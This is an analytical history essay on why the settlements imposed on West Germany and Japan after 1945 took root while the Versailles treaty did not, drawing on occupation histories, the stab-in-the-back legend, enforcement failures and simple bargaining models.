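# Why the settlements imposed on Germany and Japan after 1945 took root and the Versailles settlement did not

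## The two settlements and what it means for one to take root

Germany and the Allied powers signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, setting the terms on which Germany left the First World War. The victors of the Second World War dictated terms to Germany from May 1945, and to Japan from September 1945 until a peace treaty restored Japan's sovereignty in April 1952. These were all imposed settlements, meaning postwar terms that the defeated side had no real power to refuse or renegotiate at the time. Germany had thrown off the main military restrictions of Versailles by March 1936, and it went to war in 1939. West Germany and Japan, by contrast, kept the core of the later terms long after they had recovered their wealth, and came to defend much of it as their own.

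Explanations of the difference concern force, benefits to the defeated countries, and changes in their leaders and beliefs. Force includes how complete the defeat was and how firmly the victors enforced their terms. The benefits were chiefly economic recovery and a security guarantee (a promise by a strong state to defend another, made believable by treaty, troops or both). The occupiers also replaced part of the old elite, and the new leaders may have gone through hegemonic socialization, in which leaders of other states adopt as their own the norms of a hegemon, a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of an international order. After 1945 nearly all of these causes operated at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

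### What the victors imposed

| | Germany, 1919 | Germany, 1945–55 | Japan, 1945–52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Loss of about 27,000 square miles in Europe and of all colonies | Loss of the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers; division into four zones, then two states | Loss of the empire, including Korea and Taiwan; American rule over Okinawa until 1972 |
| Armed forces | Army of at most 100,000 men | Dissolution of all forces; a West German army only from 1955 | Dissolution of all forces; a constitution that renounces war |
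| Payments | General liability, with the sum left open until 1921 | Mainly factories and goods, zone by zone | Some removal of plant, then separate agreements with Asian states |
| Occupation | Land west of the Rhine and its bridgeheads, for up to fifteen years | The whole country; in the west until 1955 | The whole country, until 1952 |
| Form of government | No Allied prescription | Military rule, then a West German constitution subject to Allied approval | Japanese ministers under an American commander, and a constitution from his staff |

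According to Schmitt's *The Treaty of Versailles*, the territorial terms of 1919 took 6.5 million people from Germany, 3.5 million of them German speakers by German estimates. Alsace-Lorraine returned to France, and part of Schleswig went to Denmark after a vote. More than half of the lost land went to Poland, which its neighbours had partitioned out of existence in 1795. To give Poland access to the sea, Danzig, a port of over 200,000 Germans, became a free city under the League of Nations, which the treaty created. Germany also lost 26 percent of its coal and 25 percent of its iron ore mines. Under articles that Fordham University reproduces, France received the coal mines of the Saar, whose inhabitants were to choose their sovereign after fifteen years of League government. Article 119, in the French Senate's copy of the treaty, ended German title to every overseas possession. This loss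 was less serious than it sounds, because only 25,000 Germans had ever lived in the colonies.

The new borders were not mere plunder either. Schmitt notes that, by German figures, 61.2 percent of the people in the ceded eastern lands were Polish, and local votes let Germany keep some 8,000 square miles of contested territory there.

The Allies went further on armaments. They limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and allowed it only to keep order at home and control the frontiers. Germany also had to give up its General Staff, air force, tanks and chemical weapons. The German delegation had offered to accept the limit of 100,000 after a transition, provided that Germany entered the League at once as an equal and that other states gave up conscription within two years. The notes to the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German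 Army (Art. 159 to 163)* record that the Allies refused and insisted that Germany disarm first and unconditionally. But the Allies also called German disarmament a first step toward a general limitation of armaments. Because that limitation never came, German governments could cite the Allies' own words to support their grievance.

Reparations rested on Article 231, in which Germany accepted responsibility for itself and its allies for the loss and damage of a war "imposed" by their aggression. Germans read this as a confession of guilt. To guarantee that Germany carried out the treaty, Allied troops were to occupy the land west of the Rhine and withdraw in three stages, after five, ten and fifteen years. *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)*, in the US State Department's text of the treaty, also provided for an earlier withdrawal if Germany complied early, and for immediate reoccupation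 if it refused to pay. The treaty separately banned German troops and fortifications from the same land and from a strip fifty kilometres wide east of the river, with no end date.

The Allies did not govern Germany in 1919. They had refused to negotiate with Kaiser Wilhelm II, but a German revolution replaced the monarchy with a republic, and German officials went on running the country.

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took supreme authority in Germany, and for four years there was no German government. Germany lost roughly 44,000 square miles of its 1937 territory in the east, and about twelve million Germans fled or were expelled from those lands and from other parts of eastern Europe. In 1948 the three western military governors told the heads of the West German states to convene an assembly to write a constitution. They approved the result, the Basic Law,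 in May 1949, but kept wide powers over foreign policy, armament and trade. The Soviet zone became East Germany that October.

Japan kept a government throughout, but it took orders from General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. His staff drafted a new constitution in February 1946. It left the emperor as a symbol, gave power to an elected parliament and, in Article 9, renounced war and the keeping of armed forces. According to the notes to Ikenberry and Kupchan's *Socialization and hegemonic power* (1990), MacArthur's headquarters preferred the British model of government to the American one because Japan had some experience of parliamentary rule from the 1920s. The notes also mention a Truman administration statement of 6 September 1945, which aimed to give the Japanese a taste for individual liberties and a familiarity with American history and institutions.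 In both countries, as Ikenberry and Kupchan observe, American officials assumed that different institutions at home would produce a different foreign policy. The 440 articles of Versailles contained no such assumption.

No single document of 1945 corresponds to those articles. The German settlement consists of Allied decisions, the Basic Law, and agreements of 1954 and 1955 that the West German government helped negotiate. A final treaty came only in 1990. The Japanese settlement consists of a surrender, a constitution that Japan's parliament debated and amended, and the San Francisco peace treaty of 1951. Both settlements therefore became less imposed over time.

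### What followed

Versailles came into force on 10 January 1920, and Germany missed the first deadline for shrinking its army. Relations then improved. In 1925 Germany initialed the Locarno treaty, which guaranteed its western borders and which, unlike Versailles, it had helped negotiate. It joined the League in September 1926. The last occupation troops left the Rhineland on 30 June 1930, more than four years ahead of schedule. On 16 March 1935 Adolf Hitler's government restored conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. On 7 March 1936 some 30,000 German soldiers entered the demilitarized Rhineland. They stayed even after the League's Council found Germany in breach, a finding recorded in the notes in the US State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*.

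West Germany recovered most of its sovereignty in May 1955 and joined NATO the same week. It built armed forces of nearly half a million men, several times what Versailles had allowed the whole of Germany, and did not use them to reopen the settlement. It took longest to accept the eastern border, which it officially treated as unsettled for two decades, until it recognised the Oder–Neisse line in a treaty with Poland in 1970. When the two German states united in 1990, the new Germany confirmed that border as final, accepted a ceiling of 370,000 on its forces and again renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

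Japan regained its independence in 1952 with a security treaty that kept American forces there. In 1954 it created the Self-Defense Forces, which relied on a very loose reading of Article 9. But although the Japanese could legally amend their constitution from the day the occupation ended, they did not change its text for the rest of the century.

### The harshness puzzle

In September 1944 George Orwell reported a rumour that the Soviet terms for Germany would be a "super-Versailles", with partition, huge reparations and forced labour, and guessed that even the Russians would not really want it. *The Peace that Failed* (Cooper, 2020) quotes the passage and points out that the Soviets and the other Allies did want such terms, and that "super-Versailles" turned out to be a fair description of what Germany got. In the popular account of Versailles, the Germans overturned the peace because it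 was vindictive. If vindictiveness were enough, the settlement of 1945 should have failed sooner and worse.

Historians dispute how harsh Versailles was. Cooper sorts a century of argument into three schools, which hold that the terms were too harsh, too lenient, or an inconsistent mixture that injured Germany without disabling it. He himself thinks the terms, especially the payments, were not very onerous, and that Germans could not bear the defeat itself. Schmitt gives more weight to the economic damage, but his essay also contains the most useful comparison for arguing that the terms were not harsh. In the peace it imposed on Soviet Russia at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, Germany took 386,000 square miles and 46 million inhabitants, about fourteen times the land and seven times the people that Germany itself lost fifteen months later.

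The too-harsh school, at least in its simple form, has the most trouble explaining 1945. Its argument could still hold if humiliation matters more than material loss, but then Article 231 must have humiliated Germany in a way that partition did not, which is hard to believe of a country that had just watched foreign judges try its leaders at Nuremberg.

The too-lenient school does better. Its members concluded that a defeated aggressor should be weakened until it can do no harm. But their argument covers only the years when West Germany and Japan were weak. It predicts trouble once the occupiers restore a country's sovereignty and allow it to rearm, as they did in West Germany in 1955.

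The 1945 settlement mixed harshness and leniency nearly as much as the 1919 settlement did. The western Allies abolished the German state and then helped to build a new one. They banned German soldiers in 1945, but the United States proposed arming West Germany in 1950.

Following the historian Margaret MacMillan, Cooper argues that Versailles failed because all sides later lost the will to maintain it, beginning with the United States, which refused to ratify it. Searle (2021), in *An Armistice Without Peace?*, agrees that the peacemakers in Paris were not to blame. He writes that researchers have spent fifty years dismantling the idea that the peacemakers caused the 1930s, and that the hunger, revolution and lawlessness of 1919 left them little time to do better. Both argue persuasively that the treaty's text did not doom it, but neither explains why Germany needed watching after Versailles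 but, in time, hardly at all after 1945.

Cooper sets out to explain why no general war followed 1945, and for that he can reasonably point to nuclear weapons, to leaders who had seen the destruction for themselves, and to the Cold War. But a country can stay at peace and still bitterly resent the terms imposed on it. East Germany's rulers kept to the Soviet version of the settlement for forty years, yet their state fell apart within months once Moscow made clear in 1989 that it would not send troops to save it. The success that needs explaining is therefore that of the settlements with West Germany and Japan, which is narrower than the peace after 1945.

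### Compliance and acceptance

Compliance means doing what the terms require, for whatever reason. Acceptance means seeing the terms as rightful or in one's own interest, and so being willing to keep them without being forced. A settlement takes root when the defeated state, which at first complied because of enforcement, would continue to comply without it. The opposite outcome is revision, in which the state tries to overturn the terms by diplomacy, evasion or force.

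The sociologist Michael Mann made a similar distinction in a 1970 article on why people in liberal democracies put up with inequality, and Ikenberry and Kupchan apply it to relations between states. In Mann's pragmatic acceptance, a person "complies because he perceives no realistic alternative". In normative acceptance, he has adopted the moral expectations of those above him and "views his own inferior position as legitimate". Despite its name, pragmatic acceptance counts as compliance here, because it lasts only as long as no alternative looks realistic.

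Mann's pair leaves out a case that matters a good deal after 1945, in which a government thinks the terms unjust in origin, knows it could get out of them, and keeps them because it benefits from them. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* covers this case by separating three reasons for obeying a rule: coercion, self-interest and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. Acceptance as defined above includes the second and the third. Self-interest is the less durable of these two because it can reverse when circumstances change, while a belief that a rule is right may survive a period in which keeping it is against the government's interest.

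In 1919 the Germans and the Allies argued over almost exactly this distinction between acceptance and compliance. The German delegation asked for "a peace to which it can consent", and warned that one resting on oppression would not endure. It added that the Allies could get better guarantees than force, beginning with German membership of the League. The Allies, concerned with compliance, replied by quoting Woodrow Wilson on parties to the peace "whose promises have proved untrustworthy". The Germans were probably right that only consent could make the peace last, but the Allies had no easy way to check whether the new republic meant what it promised.

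It is difficult to tell from outside whether a state complies out of fear or conviction, because it does the same things in either case. Official declarations are poor evidence. In May 1935 Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany would fulfil all its obligations under Locarno as long as the other parties did, and less than ten months later he sent troops into the Rhineland and declared the treaty dissolved. How a state behaves when enforcement weakens is better evidence. Germany did badly on this test even before Hitler. Its army was hiding weapons and supporting an illegal paramilitary force from the outset, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*. West Germany did well on the same test after 1955, as did Japan after 1952.

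Even that evidence is imperfect, because American troops remained in both countries and the Soviet Union gave both a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In 1990 the four occupying powers still held legal rights over Germany as a whole, so Germany made its promises that year partly to secure unification. Only its conduct since those rights ended comes close to showing what Germany does when nobody can compel it.

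### A compliance condition

A little algebra, devised for this comparison, helps distinguish the proposed causes. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and no historian has estimated its terms.

Suppose a defeated state values life under the settlement at *s* and a successful revision at *V*. If it attempts revision, it expects the victors to stop it with probability *q*, in which case it ends up with a loss of *L*. The attempt is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* on average. The state complies when *s* is at least that much, which rearranges to

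$$q \ge \frac{V - s}{V + L}$$

If *V* = 100 and *L* = 50, a state that values the settlement at *s* = 40 complies only if it thinks the probability that the victors will stop it is at least 60/150, or 0.4. If *s* rises to 70, the required probability falls to 30/150, or 0.2. When *s* reaches *V*, the required probability is zero. The settlement has then taken root, because the state has nothing to gain from revision even if it is certain to get away with it.

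A heavier punishment can have some of the same effect. With *s* still at 40, raising *L* from 50 to 200 also lowers the required probability to 0.2. But the two routes differ once the victors lose interest. If *q* drops to zero, no value of *L* will keep the state to the settlement, because it no longer expects to be punished.

This suggests how a harsher peace could last longer. Harsh terms lower *s*, perhaps to 10, and compliance then requires a *q* of 0.6, which is much easier for victors to maintain if they occupy the entire country than if they have mostly gone home. If *s* then rises to 70 or 80 during the occupation, far fewer troops are needed to keep the state compliant. A milder peace that leaves *s* at 40 fails as soon as *q* falls below 0.4. On this reading, the severity of the first terms matters less than whether *s* rises before *q* falls.

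The model treats revision as a single all-or-nothing gamble, but Germany revised Versailles in steps, introducing conscription one year and remilitarizing the Rhineland the next. A small step is less risky than a large one, and it also lets the government learn about *q*. When nobody punished the first breach, the second looked safer. The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker, which Germany in the 1920s plainly was not.

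Still, it shows where each proposed cause would have to act:

- **Completeness of defeat** raises *q*, because a country without an army, or with foreign troops in its capital, can hardly expect a revolt to succeed. It may also lower *V*, if people have seen what another war would cost them. The legend that traitors at home had stabbed an unbeaten German army in the back worked the other way, since it told Germans that they could win next time.
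- **Enforcement** acts on *q* and *L*. What counts is the victors' action as the defeated state expects it, so a right of reoccupation on paper is worth only as much as the belief that someone will use it.
- **Security guarantees** raise *s*, because the settlement now brings protection that revision would forfeit. Where the guarantee comes with foreign garrisons, it raises *q* as well.
- **Economic recovery** raises *s* if prosperity depends on staying inside the settlement, and raises *L* because a rich country has more to lose. Recovery without that dependence could do harm, since it pays for rearmament and so lowers *q*.
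- **Replacement of elites** changes whose *s* and *V* count. A general who has lost his career and a politician who owes his office to the new constitution will not put the same numbers in.
- **Hegemonic socialization** raises *s* and lowers *V* by changing what leaders want, even where the material rewards and threats stay as they were. Ikenberry and Kupchan hold that it usually begins with coercion and inducement, and yet produces results that these cannot explain by themselves.

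## Defeat and the reach of occupation

One explanation is that a settlement takes root only if the people living under it recognize that they lost, because otherwise they will expect to do better next time. Germans had room to deny their defeat in 1918 and almost none in 1945. The argument is partly right, but it doesn't fit Japan well. Nor does it fit the Rhineland, where Germans in 1918 were far less hostile to Allied soldiers than the soldiers had expected.

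### The armistice of 1918

By late September 1918 General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, knew he had lost. *Stab-in-the-back Myth* (Barth, 2014) recounts that Ludendorff blamed the politicians in Berlin entirely and asked them to sign the armistice he needed.

In early October a new government with the backing of parliament asked Woodrow Wilson for terms. It chose Matthias Erzberger, a civilian from the Catholic Centre Party, to lead its delegation, and he met the Allied commander, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, in a railway car at Compiègne on 8 November. The monarchy fell the next day, so when Erzberger signed the armistice on 11 November, he did so on behalf of the new republic. The army's leaders had telegraphed that he should sign even if he won no concessions.

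The armistice terms left Germany unable to resume the war. According to *Occupation and Demobilization, 1918–1923*, an official US Army history (Neumann and Makowicki 2019), Germany had to surrender 5,000 artillery pieces, 25,000 machine guns and 1,700 aircraft, and to clear France, Luxembourg and Alsace-Lorraine within fifteen days. Allied troops would follow to the Rhine, at German expense, and hold bridgeheads on its far bank. Erzberger argued hard against the bridgeheads, but Foch insisted on them.

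Formally, though, this was only a truce. It ran for thirty-six days at first, as Searle points out in the *Historisches Jahrbuch*. Wilson had told the Germans on 5 November that the Allies would negotiate a peace based on his Fourteen Points, announced that January. Many Germans concluded that they had stopped fighting on agreed conditions, and they felt cheated when the treaty came.

Germany's military position also did not look like defeat. The German army in the west still had 2.5 million men, most of them on foreign soil, as Watson notes in *Stabbed at the Front*, and German troops held huge parts of eastern Europe. Barth slightly overstates the case in writing that German society had no experience of defeat because combat had not reached German territory. *Occupation during and after the War (Germany)* (Schröder and Watson, 2016) describes two Russian invasions of East Prussia in 1914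 and 1915, which killed about 1,500 civilians. But the Germans drove the Russians out, and the victory made Hindenburg a national hero and led people in the only province that had been seriously invaded to trust the army.

### The stab-in-the-back legend

The German army, which traitors had supposedly stabbed in the back, was close to collapse by October 1918. Watson argues that it had lost the will to fight, and Ludendorff had demanded an armistice a month before sailors mutinied and revolution reached Berlin. But the public learned of these events in a misleading order, with the revolution first and the surrender second, and then the troops marched home in good discipline.

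The story began before the defeat. When munitions workers went on strike in Berlin in January 1918, Barth writes, propagandists were already claiming that the front was victorious and the home front about to break. After the armistice, generals accused parliament and the government. Protestant clergy blamed moral decline, socialism and the trade unions, and sometimes the Jews. The leaders of the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group, decided to put the whole blame on the Jews. In November 1919 Hindenburg told a parliamentary committee that the socialists had sabotaged the war effort from the beginning, and the conservative German National People's Party used the story in one election campaign after another.

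The circumstances of the armistice made all this easier. Nationalists could say that nobody had defeated the army, because it was still in France and Belgium when the fighting stopped. They could also blame civilians for the armistice, since a civilian had led the delegation. Even politicians whom the legend would ruin gave it some support. Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who led the new government, told returning troops in Berlin in December 1918 that no enemy had overcome them, probably as a kindness to exhausted men.

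The legend did the settlement most harm through its effect on anyone who tried to keep it. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, argues that an occupier must above all sway the occupied country's leaders, who resist because complying loses them support at home. The legend made that loss much greater. A large part of the electorate saw a minister who carried out the treaty as continuing the work of the men they believed had betrayed the army. Two former officers shot Erzberger dead in August 1921.

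### Surrender in 1945

In January 1943, at Casablanca, Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, so that the enemy would get no promises in return for laying down its arms. He had 1918 in mind, and told reporters in July 1944 that practically all Germans denied having surrendered in the last war, but that this time they were going to know it.

Reiter's *How Wars End* (2010) explains such a policy more generally, arguing that states hold out for absolute victory when they fear that the enemy will go back on any lesser deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to trust because the side making it will have reason to break it once it has grown stronger. By 1943 Hitler had broken so many promises that a negotiated peace with him was hardly worth discussing.

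This time German officers, rather than civilians, had to sign the surrender. General Alfred Jodl signed at Reims on 7 May 1945, and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed in Soviet-occupied Berlin the following night. The British arrested the last German government on 23 May. On 5 June the four Allied commanders declared that their governments had assumed supreme authority in Germany, including every power of the German government, the high command and the local authorities. The Allies had made no promises that Germans could later accuse them of breaking.

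Japan's surrender was less absolute than Germany's. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of the Japanese armed forces but said they would leave once Japan had disarmed and had a peaceful government of its people's choosing. Emperor Hirohito himself announced the surrender by radio on 15 August. On 2 September the foreign minister signed for the government and the army's chief of staff for the armed forces. Washington then told MacArthur that his authority did not rest on any contract with Japan.

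The promise to leave may well have helped him anyway. In *Occupational Hazards*, a comparative study of why occupations succeed or fail, Edelstein (2004) argues that people resist an occupier less when they believe it will hand power back in good time.

### Did the ending matter, or the people who described it?

The people who spread the stab-in-the-back legend would probably have tried something similar however the war had ended. Ludendorff knew he had lost. The Pan-German League chose whom to blame for strategic reasons, and propagandists had most of the story ready in January 1918, ten months before the armistice. If so, the way the fighting stopped mattered little, and the real mistake was to leave discredited generals and their friends free to explain the defeat.

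But the stab-in-the-back lie could succeed only if people were willing to believe it. In 1918 Germans watched their society fall apart in their daily lives, but they could not see the front. Barth makes this point himself, although his article is also the best evidence for how deliberately elites spread the story.

German nationalists had far better material for a story of betrayal after 1945 than after 1918, so postwar Germany comes close to a test of whether such a story would take hold again. On 20 July 1944 German officers had actually tried to kill Hitler, who went on the radio that night and compared them with the traitors of November 1918. After the war Otto Ernst Remer, who had commanded the guard battalion that helped put down the plot in Berlin, repeatedly called the conspirators traitors. His Socialist Reich Party peaked at 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951, and the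 Federal Constitutional Court banned it the next year. The western Allies had ended newspaper licensing in 1949, so Remer had some time to make his case in public, but no large party adopted it.

Remer's failure is not a clean test, because either of two changes might account for it. The Germans of 1945 had seen their country lose. For four years after the surrender, the Allies had also decided who could publish a newspaper or found a party, which took away nationalist leaders' platforms and made it hard to spread a legend.

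Japan's case suggests that having an army on foreign soil at the surrender is not enough to produce a legend of betrayal. In August 1945 about 3.5 million Japanese servicemen were still overseas, many of them in armies in China that had not been routed, and no Allied soldier had fought on the four main islands. Some officers did occupy the palace grounds on the last night of the war to try to stop the emperor's surrender broadcast. But American bombers had burned more than sixty cities, so civilians could see how the war was going without an invasion. Anyone who wanted to blame the surrender on traitors would also have had to accuse the emperor first.

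The original claim is therefore too strict. People can recognize defeat without enemy troops fighting their way through their country, but they have to see it for themselves or hear it from someone whom nationalists cannot easily disown. Germans in 1918 did neither. The elites also matter more than the claim implies, since the legend needed respected men with access to newspapers, pulpits and parliament to keep it going for fifteen years. The Allies of 1918 could do little about those men, most of whom lived outside the occupied zone.

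### The Rhineland, 1918–1930

More than a million Allied soldiers advanced into Germany on 1 December 1918, according to *American Military Government of Occupied Germany, 1918-1920* (Hunt, 1943), the report of the American officer in charge of civil affairs. 1914-1918-Online's *Occupation after the War (Belgium and France)* (2015) puts the occupied area at 6.5 percent of German territory, with about seven million inhabitants. Roughly eight in nine Germans never lived under the occupation.

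The Americans sent about 250,000 men. In the first half of 1919 the French had more than 220,000 troops and the Belgians 20,000. By February 1920 the French had 94,000 and the Belgians 16,000. Schröder and Watson put the French force at about 95,000 when the occupation began, but that looks like the 1920 figure.

Edelstein classes the Rhineland occupation as a security occupation, meant only to stop the occupied country from becoming a threat. The occupiers disagreed even about what that required. Foch wanted the Rhine to be Germany's military frontier, and some French officers encouraged the minority of Rhinelanders who hoped for a separate state. Britain and the United States resisted. General Tasker Bliss, the American representative on the Allies' Supreme War Council, opposed any occupation because he thought it would encourage militarism on the Allied side.

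These differences soon affected the troops. Foch ordered French divisions into the British and American bridgeheads, but the British would not let them into Cologne. General John Pershing, the American commander, declined to carry out the order at Coblenz, so Foch gave the southern third of that bridgehead to the French army.

German government carried on much as before in the American zone. Foch announced that German laws would stay in force as long as they did not endanger his armies. Before entering a town, American officers sent for its mayor and promised to respect local government if the inhabitants stayed peaceful. The American ordinances of December 1918 covered identity papers, weapons, alcohol, public meetings, the post, photographs and pigeons. Hunt did hope to change German minds, and proposed spending the fines from American military courts on a library in Coblenz, where Germans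 could read about American democracy, and on help for an institute in Berlin that would circulate American scientific literature.

The troops had expected hatred but met very little. Neumann and Makowicki describe a farmer who invited an army chaplain and a captain home for dinner and schnapps. They also describe discharged German soldiers, many still in uniform, who were "curious, almost friendly". Edelstein quotes the army's own history of the occupation, according to which most of the resentment was among the conquerors.

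These accounts agree too well to dismiss, although nearly all of them are American and the inhabitants had good reason to be polite to the soldiers. The American zone had 893,000 inhabitants, fewer than four for every soldier. Hunt adds that, with very few exceptions, German officials cooperated.

Edelstein argues that people whose country lies in ruins accept an occupier as a necessary evil because they need help to rebuild, and he gives the Rhineland as an example. But the Rhineland was not in ruins. Brigadier General Johnson Hagood, who had just come from the devastated parts of France, thought that Coblenz "showed no sign of war", with food, clothing and toys on display in the shops. Provisions were scarce across the region, which may have made the Americans more welcome. But relief that the war was over, fear of revolution and hope for a mild peace from Wilson seem at least as likely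 to explain the welcome.

The goodwill ended in the spring of 1919, when the treaty's terms became known and people in the occupied territory rallied against them. By mid-June Allied troops were gathering at the Rhine crossings in case Germany refused to sign.

A civilian body, the Inter-Allied Rhineland High Commission, took over in January 1920 and governed by decree from Coblenz. Its French president, Paul Tirard, followed a policy of "peaceful penetration", trying to win people over with cultural events and special benefits. Meanwhile officers and their families moved into Rhinelanders' homes, and fights between soldiers and civilians became common. German nationalists ran a racist campaign against France's colonial troops, which foreign newspapers took up. The worst violence came in 1923, when France and Belgium also occupied the Ruhr.

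The occupiers left one after another. The American government ordered all its troops home in March 1922 but decided in June to keep about 1,200 there, according to *Withdrawal 1922–1923*, a regional history of the American presence. Those troops left in 1923, and the French took over their zone. A map in FASoS's *New Research Perspectives on the Allied Occupation of the Rhineland* shows the Allies leaving the remaining areas in 1926, 1929 and 1930.

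The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The end of the First World War and the Allied occupation* credits the early end of the occupation to the rapprochement policy of Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister from 1923 until his death in 1929. Germans showed the Allies little gratitude for it. As the last troops left in June 1930, the garrison towns held "liberation celebrations". In September the Nazi party, which promised a more radical revision of the Versailles settlement than any other party, won 18 percent of the national vote.

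Schröder and Watson conclude that the occupation promoted German nationalism and strengthened the wish to overturn Versailles, if necessary by force. That is plausible for Germany as a whole, but the election results do not show it clearly. The Nazi share of the vote was below the national average around Cologne and Coblenz, where most voters were Catholic, and above it in the Palatinate, which the French had also occupied. The occupation may have strengthened nationalism less among the people who lived under it than among Germans elsewhere who read about it.

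### Whole countries

| | Rhineland | Western Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven and a half years, 1918–30 | Ten years, 1945–55 | Almost seven years, 1945–52 |
| Troops at the start | More than a million, about 250,000 of them American | About 1.6 million American, besides the British and French | About 450,000 |
| Area | A border region | The whole of the western zones | The whole country |
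| Government | German officials, under Allied decrees | Military governors, then a West German government under Allied supervision | Japanese ministers under American orders |
| Press and schools | Restrictions to protect the troops | Licensed newspapers, vetted teachers, new textbooks | Censored newspapers, suspended courses, new textbooks |

The Rhineland occupation after the First World War lasted longer than the occupation of either Germany or Japan after 1945, and it began with more soldiers relative to the population. Japan had about 72 million people in 1945, so MacArthur started with one soldier for every 160 of them, compared with one for every three or four people in the American part of the Rhineland. American forces in Germany shrank from about 1.6 million at the surrender in 1945 to roughly 200,000 by the end of 1946. More soldiers or more years in the Rhineland would probably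 not have saved the Versailles settlement, because the occupiers had so little say over the rest of Germany.

After 1945 the Allies carried out what Edelstein calls comprehensive occupations, in which they set out to remake the occupied country's political and economic system. In Germany they ruled directly at first. The Americans closed the existing newspapers and licensed new ones, and reopened the schools with teachers they had vetted. In 1947 the Allied Control Council, which the four powers ran jointly, abolished Prussia, the largest German state. Even so, Germans did most of the day-to-day work of government. The Americans appointed German mayors as they advanced, and allowed the first local elections in their zone in January 1946.

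MacArthur had also planned to put Japan under direct military government. His staff had the proclamations ready on the day of the surrender ceremony, but the Japanese foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, persuaded him to withdraw them. MacArthur then governed by sending directives to the Japanese cabinet, while keeping the right to act on his own if it failed to obey. This was partly necessary because the Americans had far too few people who could read Japanese. They ruled directly only in places they had taken by force, such as Okinawa.

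Ruling Japan through its own government did not make the occupation any gentler in substance. According to Marcum, Japanese politicians resisted American demands on reform, economic policy and rearmament because complying would hurt them politically at home, but the Americans dictated terms anyway. In December 1945 MacArthur's headquarters suspended all teaching of morals, history and geography until new textbooks were ready. In the meantime pupils had to ink out militarist passages in the old ones.

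Indirect rule could have exposed Japanese ministers to the same blame that German politicians took in 1919 for carrying out foreign demands. But MacArthur could stop the ministers' rivals from using their cooperation against them, which the commissioners in Coblenz could never do for a minister in Berlin. His censors banned criticism of the occupation and even any mention that his staff had drafted the constitution.

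Censorship could delay such attacks but could not make anyone agree with the terms. After 1952 conservative politicians were free to say that foreigners had written Japan's constitution, and often did, but they never secured the two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament needed even to put an amendment to a popular vote.

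## Enforcing the Versailles terms, 1919–1936

The Allies disarmed Germany in 1919 but left it most of what it would need to rearm. In 1925 it had about 62 million people to France's 40 million, and it still had the coal and steel of the Ruhr. The Allies could make Germany comply while it was weak, but had much less reason to expect compliance once it was strong. Between 1919 and 1936 they tried guarantees, inspection, occupation and conciliation, but found no lasting way to secure compliance.

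### Why German promises lost value

The Allies stopped short of absolute victory in 1918, which left them with the commitment problem that Reiter describes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains when such a problem makes war rational, even though both sides would prefer to avoid the losses of fighting.

In his model, a rising state (here Germany) and a declining one (here France) divide something worth 1 a year. Each year Germany demands a share, and France accepts or fights. If they fight, Germany wins with probability *p*₁ this year or a higher probability *p*₂ in any later year. The winner takes everything from then on, and the war reduces France's payoff once by *c*. Both states value next year's gains at *δ* times this year's.

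Once it is stronger, Germany will demand *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *δ*), the most that France would concede rather than fight. It may promise today to ask for less, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. The best it can offer now is to let France have everything for one year. France does better to fight at once if even that is too little, which happens when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, that France's losses from war equal two years' worth of the whole stake, and that Germany's chance of winning jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. The left side is then 0.35 and the right side 0.02, so France should fight. It can expect a total of 7 from fighting now but at most 3.7 from waiting, because Germany will take 70 percent of the stake every year from the second year on.

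The result is different if Germany recovers slowly. The same inequality applies to each year of a gradual rise. If Germany's chance of winning, *p*, climbs from 0.1 by 0.02 a year, the left side starts at 0.008 and then shrinks, so there is no year in which France would do better to fight. After twenty years Germany has the same even chance of winning, and France's share has fallen from 0.88 to 0.3.

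France will also hold back if it thinks war would be terrible enough. This case needs a separate calculation, because the formula works only while Germany's later demand is less than the whole stake. With the sudden jump from 0.1 to 0.5, France would rather lose everything from the second year on than fight a war that costs more than 8. After about 1.4 million of their men had died, many French people probably put the cost of another war at least that high.

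Fearon's model does not require bad intentions. The two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the state that expects to become weaker fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. Fearon adds that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. The disarmament clauses forced Germany to do something similar, but Germany had the industry to rebuild an army within a few years.

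The model fits French fears in the 1920s better than it fits the outbreak of war in 1939. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that in such a model a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows. Yet Germany was rising in the 1930s, and it started the war.

### The guarantee that lapsed

Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, first wanted to detach the Rhineland from Germany and keep Allied troops on the Rhine permanently. He gave this up in return for the fifteen-year occupation and separate treaties with Britain and the United States, signed on 28 June 1919. Both countries promised to aid France at once if Germany attacked it without provocation, but the British promise would take effect only if the United States ratified its treaty.

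Woodrow Wilson needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the main treaty. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*, he had offended senators by taking none of them to Paris, and the Republicans, who had won control in 1918, thought the League of Nations took too much sovereignty from the country. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed fourteen reservations, which Wilson refused. Wilson was least willing to compromise on Article 10 of the League's Covenant, in which members promised to protect one another against aggression. Cooper says Wilson regarded this article as the central issue.

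On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the version of the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records, and then the original text by 53 to 38. In March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The Senate never voted on the guarantee to France, so the British promise lapsed too. In 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany that left out the League.

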